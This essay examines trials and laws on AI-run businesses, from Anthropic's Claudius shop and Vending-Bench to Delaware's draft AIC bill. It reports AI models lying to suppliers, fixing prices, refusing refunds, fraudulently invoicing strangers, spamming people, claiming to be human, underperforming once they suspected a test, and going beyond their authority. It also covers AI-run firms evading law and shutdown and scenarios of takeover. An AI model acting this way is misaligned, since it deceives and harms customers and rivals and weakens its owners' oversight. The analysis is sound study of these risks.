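An AI manager might serve its owner's goal badly, for example by selling goods for less than they cost. Or it might pursue the goal too single-mindedly and cheat suppliers, because the owner asked for profit and didn't mention honesty. In both cases a person chose the goal. People would have even less control if the system pursued a goal that nobody had set.

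### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which a version of the company's AI model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real settings. The two companies told Claudius to make a profit and let it decide what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as Claudius's wholesaler.

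During the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025, Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which became popular after an employee jokingly asked for one. Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

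By December 2025, Anthropic had switched Claudius to newer models, and the loss-making weeks had largely ended. Claudius also had machines in New York and London. It could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic considers one of the most useful changes. It still had to ask a human before buying anything.

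Employees also stopped some mistakes that no purchasing rule would have caught. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to go ahead until a colleague explained that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee had to tell it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

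Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who had a Claudius machine in their newsroom, talked Claudius into giving away its entire stock and bankrupted it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Claudius served its owners' goal badly, mostly by giving customers what they asked for.

### An AI boss for an AI shopkeeper

In the later phase, Anthropic also organised its AI agents as a small company. Claudius's new chief executive, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. A new colleague, Clothius, designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise.

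Cash, the shop's chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of items given away. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it, as a discount does. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and refused more than 100. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

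Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so they tended to make the same mistakes. If a manager misses one bad deal in ten and a supervisor independently misses one in ten, only one bad deal in a hundred gets past both. But if the supervisor misses exactly the same deals as the manager, one in ten still gets through. Clothius did better, probably because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

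The trial cannot isolate the effect of this structure, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and its employees grew tired of haggling. It still gives a board some reason to doubt that a second AI system can replace the board's own supervision of the first.

### A year of simulated vending machines

Andon Labs had already been testing models in simulation with *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025). The early models could often make a profit from a vending machine, but every one failed in some runs. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

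In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs sets the goal by telling the model in its instructions that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year, and nobody overrules the model before then.

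By September 2026, the best models were multiplying their starting money about thirtyfold. The average final balance of xAI's Grok models had risen from $35 to more than $10,000 within a few versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also describes the models' behavior, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds details about Claude Opus 5.

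| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids; proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected price-fixing |

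Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

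Individual lies can therefore be profitable, but the most profitable model in the table did not need them. This is weak evidence against the fear that competition must favour dishonest managers. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* had earlier found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Those predecessors had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. These results cover too few models to settle the question.

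### The price agreement

In the competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which the models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed.

Suppose three sellers share 90 customers. At $2.15 each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. A seller who drops to $2.14 and wins every customer makes $57.60. In the game, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation, then matched the lower price. Sol complained to the simulated head office and demanded a penalty.

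Head office replied to every message that it had received the report and might or might not act on it. It never intervened. Andon Labs designed it that way, so the game cannot show what models would do under an attentive owner. But the owner's direction in this game was only nominal. It set the goal of profit and did not use the reports it received.

The models also had reason to think that no real people would suffer. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud when the testers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easy an offence is to detect than on how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one test.

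Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look less capable. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a test of running a vending machine in November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model recalled the research paper behind the test and mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices.

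### Real shops and real money

Results have been much worse outside the simulation. Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent called Mona in charge of its budget and operations, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes. According to *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, the staff told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it needed.

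The café opened in mid-April 2026 and soon took in more than $5,700. But less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000, much of which had been spent on setup. Mona, which controlled the budget, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches. Willison (2026) relates in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

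At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone, though the company added "For now." In August 2026 the shop's AI manager decided to fire an employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop other than advertising Andon Labs. If he is right, Andon Labs may not mind that the shop loses money, and the losses are a poor guide to how an AI system would run a business that had to survive.

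Andon Labs removed the human staff from its newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece, and they chose the product, built the website and bought the advertising without human help. Andon Labs ranked them by profit, but the businesses could not contact strangers uninvited and had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

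| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and Astra, the model that ranked first, sold nothing. It had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be the most profitable course, as 新智元 reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Astra was right about profit, since leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses, but someone who puts up $1,000 to start a company presumably wants it to do business. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so the trial is better evidence of how the models behave than of how much they could eventually earn.

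AI models behaved worse in a trial without such rules. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. After its email providers blocked Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 for sending too much email, it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and sent them spam. None of the models earned anything, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

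These models pursued their goal too single-mindedly, and they did it badly. A model that was better at fraud would have been more dangerous, and the rising scores in the simulation suggest that incompetence won't limit the harm for long. Clearer instructions may help, although in the *Moloch's Bargain* experiments most models became more deceptive despite instructions to be truthful.

### A company for an AI chief executive

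All of these were new or tiny businesses. In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced that it would buy an established software company for up to $1 million and let its AI run the company, aiming to double revenue in six months. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reports that Skyfall was looking for very small firms that sell software to other businesses. The AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would withdraw gradually, according to Gizmodo. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* reports that people would keep the legal duties, such as signing the purchase, setting up the bank account and filing taxes.

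Even if Skyfall had bought a company on the day of the announcement, the six months would not end until January 2027. A fair test would also need a better target than doubling revenue, because a firm can do that while losing money, for example by spending $2 on advertising for every extra $1 of sales. An AI system could therefore meet Skyfall's goal and ruin the company. Skyfall's founders chose that target and, as the owners, could change it.

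### Albania's virtual minister

Governments have tended to be more cautious than their announcements suggest. In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, the state's purchases from private companies. He promised it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella, which a government agency had developed with Microsoft, had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents.

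The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister, so a human politician answered to parliament for it. Diella was therefore not a minister in the ordinary legal sense. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. Rama said that decisions on tenders would pass from the ministries to Diella in stages, but the government did not explain at the time how people would oversee those decisions.

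Even if Diella came to choose the winners, people could still steer the choice. Suppose an official writes a tender for a bridge and requires bidders to have built three bridges of exactly that length, which only a friend's company has done. Software that applied the criteria correctly would award the contract to the friend. Companies can't bribe the person who marks the bids if an AI system does the marking, but they can still bribe the person who writes the criteria. Whoever maintains the software also gains influence.

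Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. Claimants could appeal, but many never saw the notices, which went to online accounts they had stopped using. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings, it reversed 93% of them.

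Like Robodebt in Australia, this was fairly simple software, and people chose its goal of catching fraud and recovering money. Its errors badly harmed claimants but had little effect on the agency, at least until the lawsuits, whereas a shop that made mistakes on that scale would have lost its customers.

### Goals that nobody set

Some of the AI managers departed from their instructions. In the spring of 2025, Claudius claimed to be human and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Later, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, a model called Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours.

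None of this looks much like an organisation with purposes of its own. A system with its own goal would pursue it in different circumstances, accept losses to achieve it and try to stop anyone from changing it. Claudius went back to selling snacks, and Anthropic largely ended the night-time conversations by rewriting the instructions. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested "Big Dawg". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had won the post. The people running the trial took back control and gave the job to Cash.

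These trials are only weak evidence that AI managers will stay correctable. The budgets were small, most of the trials were short, and an AI with the goal of keeping its position would have gained little by resisting. The owners also watched the AI unusually closely because that was the purpose of the trials, whereas ordinary owners hire managers so they can stop supervising the work themselves.

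The price agreements come closer to what Hillis meant by goals that nobody in a company chose. Andon Labs asked each model only to make money, and some of the models found that fixing prices was a way to do it. An owner who wanted profit without cartels could have said so, and then checked. If she had left every report unanswered, as the simulated head office in effect did, she would have owned a price-fixing business without having decided to fix prices.

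## Who the law requires to be in charge

The AI agent Luna can run Andon Market because Andon Labs, a company run by people, leased the shop and employs its staff. Company law usually requires a human in some role. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 have their legal home in Delaware. The state requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than another company. The United Kingdom requires only one director to be a natural person.

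These rules determine who sits on the board, but not who makes the decisions. English law calls someone whose instructions the directors habitually follow a *shadow director*, and can hold that person to some of a director's duties. But a shadow director has to be a person, so software could not be one even if the directors always obeyed it.

A human director may also do almost nothing. In 1998 a review for the British government estimated that residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 people, held about 15,000 company directorships. Three residents appeared to hold between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Someone with 2,000 directorships who works 2,000 hours a year has one hour for each company. All of these companies had a natural person as a director, but other people ran them.

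### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law might already allow a company with no people in it. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, which needs no board. Its owners, called members, set most of its rules in a contract called an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement for it.
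3. The agreement provides that the LLC will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC could still own property and sign contracts, and the software would decide what it did. Nobody would have the right to change the agreement, because the only person who had that right would have left.

The last step is the most doubtful. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thought an operating agreement could override this rule in some states. He also suggested a fallback in which two LLCs become each other's only member. Critics doubted a court would accept either arrangement, since legislators plainly had not meant to create companies without people.

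In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argued that governments would find it very hard to keep software from controlling companies. A company can register in one state, do business in all the others, and move its registration if the rules change. States also have a financial reason to allow AI-run companies. Suppose one pays $1,000 a year in fees to the state where it registers and does $5,000 of harm, spread evenly over the fifty states. That state suffers only $100 of the harm, so it gains $900, while the country as a whole loses $4,000. LoPucki added that American governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they would struggle to enforce a ban.

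Delaware has the motive LoPucki described. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to the news site Spotlight Delaware. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told a meeting in June 2026 that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". But Delaware is also proposing to supervise these companies closely, which it would have less reason to do if it cared only about fees.

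### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill that would create the *artificial intelligence company*, or AIC. Businesses could try it out in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chief justice would decide which businesses to admit.

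An AI agent manages the AIC and may decide when to pay money to the owner. It must stay within the company's stated purpose, which can be anything lawful except banking, and keep a signed record of every action. Only the owner may sue in the company's name, although the draft's main author told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

Under this draft, people may manage an AIC only as a stopgap. If it loses its AI agent, the owner has to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has gone without an AI agent for 30 days.

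Each AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The general rules allow the member to be a person or a Delaware company, but the sandbox admits only organisations. The member keeps the means to take back what it has delegated, because it can change the AI agent's training and abilities, read every record, and dissolve the AIC at any time.

The draft requires little human involvement. The member names an individual to act on its behalf, but the draft does not make this representative liable for the AIC's debts or require him to understand the AI agent. If the member is a corporation, its directors must be human, but an LLC has no such rule. The draft forbids one AIC from owning another, which blocks the simplest version of Bayern's arrangement, in which two companies own each other. But its wording would allow an AIC to own an ordinary LLC that owned another AIC, so a longer circle of ownership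 might be possible if the committee failed to notice it.

The member must supply enough money to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. If the minimum were $1 million, an AIC with debts of $3 million would need more than $4 million in assets, including at least $1 million in cash or similar assets.

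If the AIC meets this test when it harms someone, the member generally does not have to pay unless it used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. If an AIC with $4.5 million in assets causes $10 million of damage, the liability rule lets its victims claim only against the AIC, which cannot pay them in full. But another clause requires the member to keep adding money whenever the AIC falls short, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Taken literally, this would make the member pay the rest. The draft does not explain how to reconcile the two clauses, which matters because a member that might owe millions has much more reason to supervise its AI agent than one that would owe nothing.

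To enter the sandbox, an applicant must swear that it can terminate its AI agent when the trial ends, or sooner if the state withdraws permission, and must describe its emergency measures. The committee judges whether these plans are sufficient, but the draft does not require the applicant to demonstrate a shutdown before the AIC starts trading. Officials can suspend a trial immediately and order the AIC's dissolution if they have reasonable grounds to think the AIC is breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents.

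Each trial can last up to 24 months, the sandbox closes after 30 months, and the law expires three years after enactment unless legislators extend it. During a trial, AICs may test their business only with other organisations. Andon Market apparently could not take part, because it sells to individual shoppers.

Legislators would learn more from the trial than the public would. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit a company.

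Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November 2026. Legislators are expected to consider it in January, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, and it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass. Congress may also intervene. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan in October and warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). A federal law could stop states from competing in the way LoPucki feared, but it could not stop other countries from doing so.

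### Argentina's promoter

*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that Argentina's government has sent to Congress. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that could trade without any shareholders, but even the most autonomous version would still need two human roles. A legal representative would act for the company wherever the law requires a person's signature, and a promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation.

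Delaware would still require an owner but limit the owner's losses, while Argentina would let the company continue without one but put the promoter's own savings at risk. That risk gives the promoter a strong reason to check the company before it opens, but five years later he may have no power over it and no reason to watch it. The company would still have a representative, but he may do nothing except sign documents.

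### Fines without prison

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre think that AI-run companies, which they call machine corporations or M-corps, would escape much of the law that restrains human managers (their paper is summarised in Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). The state can fine or dissolve an M-corp, but it cannot imprison anyone for its decisions.

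Suppose an illegal scheme would earn a company $10 million, with a one in five chance that prosecutors catch it and impose a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so a manager that cared only about profit would go ahead. A human manager would also face a one in five chance of prison, and she would receive only part of the $10 million. The state could try to deter the M-corp by raising the fine above $50 million. But if the M-corp has only $8 million, it can't pay more than that, so the expected fine is at most $1.6 million.

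Prison restrains human managers less than this example suggests, because they rarely go there. The law professor Brandon Garrett found that when American prosecutors settled criminal cases with companies between 2001 and 2014, they charged individuals in only about a third of those cases. An M-corp's owner could also go to prison if she had told it to break the law. Hoel and Aguirre's argument is strongest when the owner did not know what the M-corp was doing, or when it has no owner.

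Copying makes the problem worse. In their scenario, someone registers thousands of M-corps in the Marshall Islands, which already allows companies run through blockchain software, and they do business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the others file court challenges, move its assets out of reach and form new companies to hold them. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes something similar, in which a company creates another company to break the law for it and then cease to exist. Criminals already use shell companies this way, but they need accomplices, who want to be paid and may talk to the police, and software could do much of the accomplices' work.

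Prosecutors would also have trouble proving what an M-corp intended, since the evidence could be spread over millions of pages of an AI system's reasoning. Delaware's draft addresses this by presuming that an AI agent intended its actions and any consequences a careful person would have foreseen. The agent's company could try to rebut this presumption, but prosecutors would not have to start by searching the logs.

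Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also want AI agents registered under a human supervisor and a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read. They have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human, which is what many of Sark's directors in effect did.

### Would legal status make AI easier to control?

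Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail because software can already trade by itself. Without a legal way to operate in America, it would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that courts can't reach. A registered company, by contrast, has an address, money set aside for damages, and a record of its actions. *How to Count AIs* supports part of this argument. An AI system may consist of many copies and sub-agents that come and go, but a company would give victims one lasting defendant with a human owner behind it.

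Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are not neutral. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that she would help run the programme and that his firm, Norm Ai, is helping to build it. Their argument is also stronger for businesses that want to obey the law. Someone who wants to avoid supervision does not have to apply to the sandbox, and Nay himself has argued that existing law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company.

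Courts can also hold people responsible without giving AI any legal status. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. Since January 2026, California has barred those who develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) warns that giving AI legal status could let people escape responsibility again. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect damages from the car, which owns nothing. Delaware's capital rule is meant to prevent this, but whether it worked would depend on how much capital it required.

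In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue instead for letting some AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. They mean systems that have goals of their own and could resist being turned off. If people can delete such a system or take what it produces whenever they like, it has little to gain from cooperating, and both sides have a reason to attack first. Suppose the system would gain 10 from attacking people and 1 a year from trading with them. It does better by trading if it can rely on its contracts for more than ten years, but it may do better by attacking if nobody will enforce them.

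This could make a violent takeover less likely while making gradual disempowerment more likely. An AI system that traded successfully for decades might own a great deal, and people would keep their bargaining power only if they still had something useful to it. They would have something to sell, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types quickly, for example, still gains by hiring a typist. But people might not earn enough from this trade to live on.

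People would keep some power over an AI system whose rights came from owning or running a company, because states create companies and can dissolve them. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider this an off-switch already. They are more concerned with future systems that might deserve the legal status of a human being, and argue that a state could lawfully suspend even these if it preserved them so that they could run again.

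When a court dissolves a company, the company loses its right to own property and make contracts, but its software is not turned off, and another company can be running a copy the same afternoon. Delaware's draft is better than a power to dissolve companies alone, because it also requires the ability to terminate the agent. Neither would help much against the thousands of Marshall Islands companies that Hoel and Aguirre describe, which Delaware did not create and cannot dissolve. Governments might get further by cutting such companies off from banks, as Hoel and Aguirre suggest.

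### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has human directors and shareholders like any other large company, but it gives a few named people unusually firm control. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, after the company filed to sell shares to the public. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. Through a company, the seven co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

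The arrangement partly separates control of the company from a financial stake in it. A trustee who owns no shares gains nothing directly when the share price rises, so she has less reason than most directors to prioritize it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

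Anthropic still needs investors and customers, so its founders cannot ignore profit. Their control also leaves public shareholders with almost no way to correct them. Investors at other companies have sometimes used such power well, for example by tying executives' pay to long-term results. And if the founders began approving whatever Claude recommended, they would lose real authority even though they still held 50.1% of the vote.

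### Directing the company or carrying the liability

The rules and proposals ask quite different things of the humans they require.

| | Who has to be human | What they can decide | What they may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Every director | Anything within the board's power | Damages if they breach their duties |
| Delaware's draft AIC | The member's representative | Whatever the member lets them decide | Nothing merely for holding the role |
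| Argentina's bill | A representative and a promoter | The representative signs where the law requires a person | The promoter's liability at formation has no limit |
| Hoel and Aguirre's proposal | At least one person in each company | Enough to have real control | They are responsible for what the company does |

A person who is liable for a system she can barely influence can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when the system fails. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly responsible because she could have braked, but Uber had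 designed her job so that she had to watch a car that almost never needed her to act.

Liability can also make people pay attention to what they approve. In 2011 an Australian court ruled against directors of the Centro property group who had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on their staff and auditors, but the judge held that directors have to read and understand the accounts themselves. A court that took the same view of AI would not excuse a director who had approved an AI system's plan without understanding it.

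The two cases differ partly in what the responsible person could do. Suppose someone is paid $50,000 a year to be the responsible human for an AI-run company, and each year she has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 million. Her expected loss is $10,000 a year. If she can halve the risk by spending $3,000 worth of her time on supervision, she saves $5,000, so she has a financial reason to supervise. If she cannot see the company's records or overrule its software, supervision saves her nothing, and raising her liability to $3 million would only lead her to ask for a higher fee.

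The law would therefore have to give the required human access to the company's records and the power to stop its software, and limit how many companies one person could serve. Delaware's draft gives the member this access and power, but lets the member be an organisation. Even a person who had both might approve everything, as people often do with automated advice. Regulators could check by having the AI agent occasionally submit a plan that any attentive person would reject, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Someone who approved several of these plans in a row would not really be in charge of the company.
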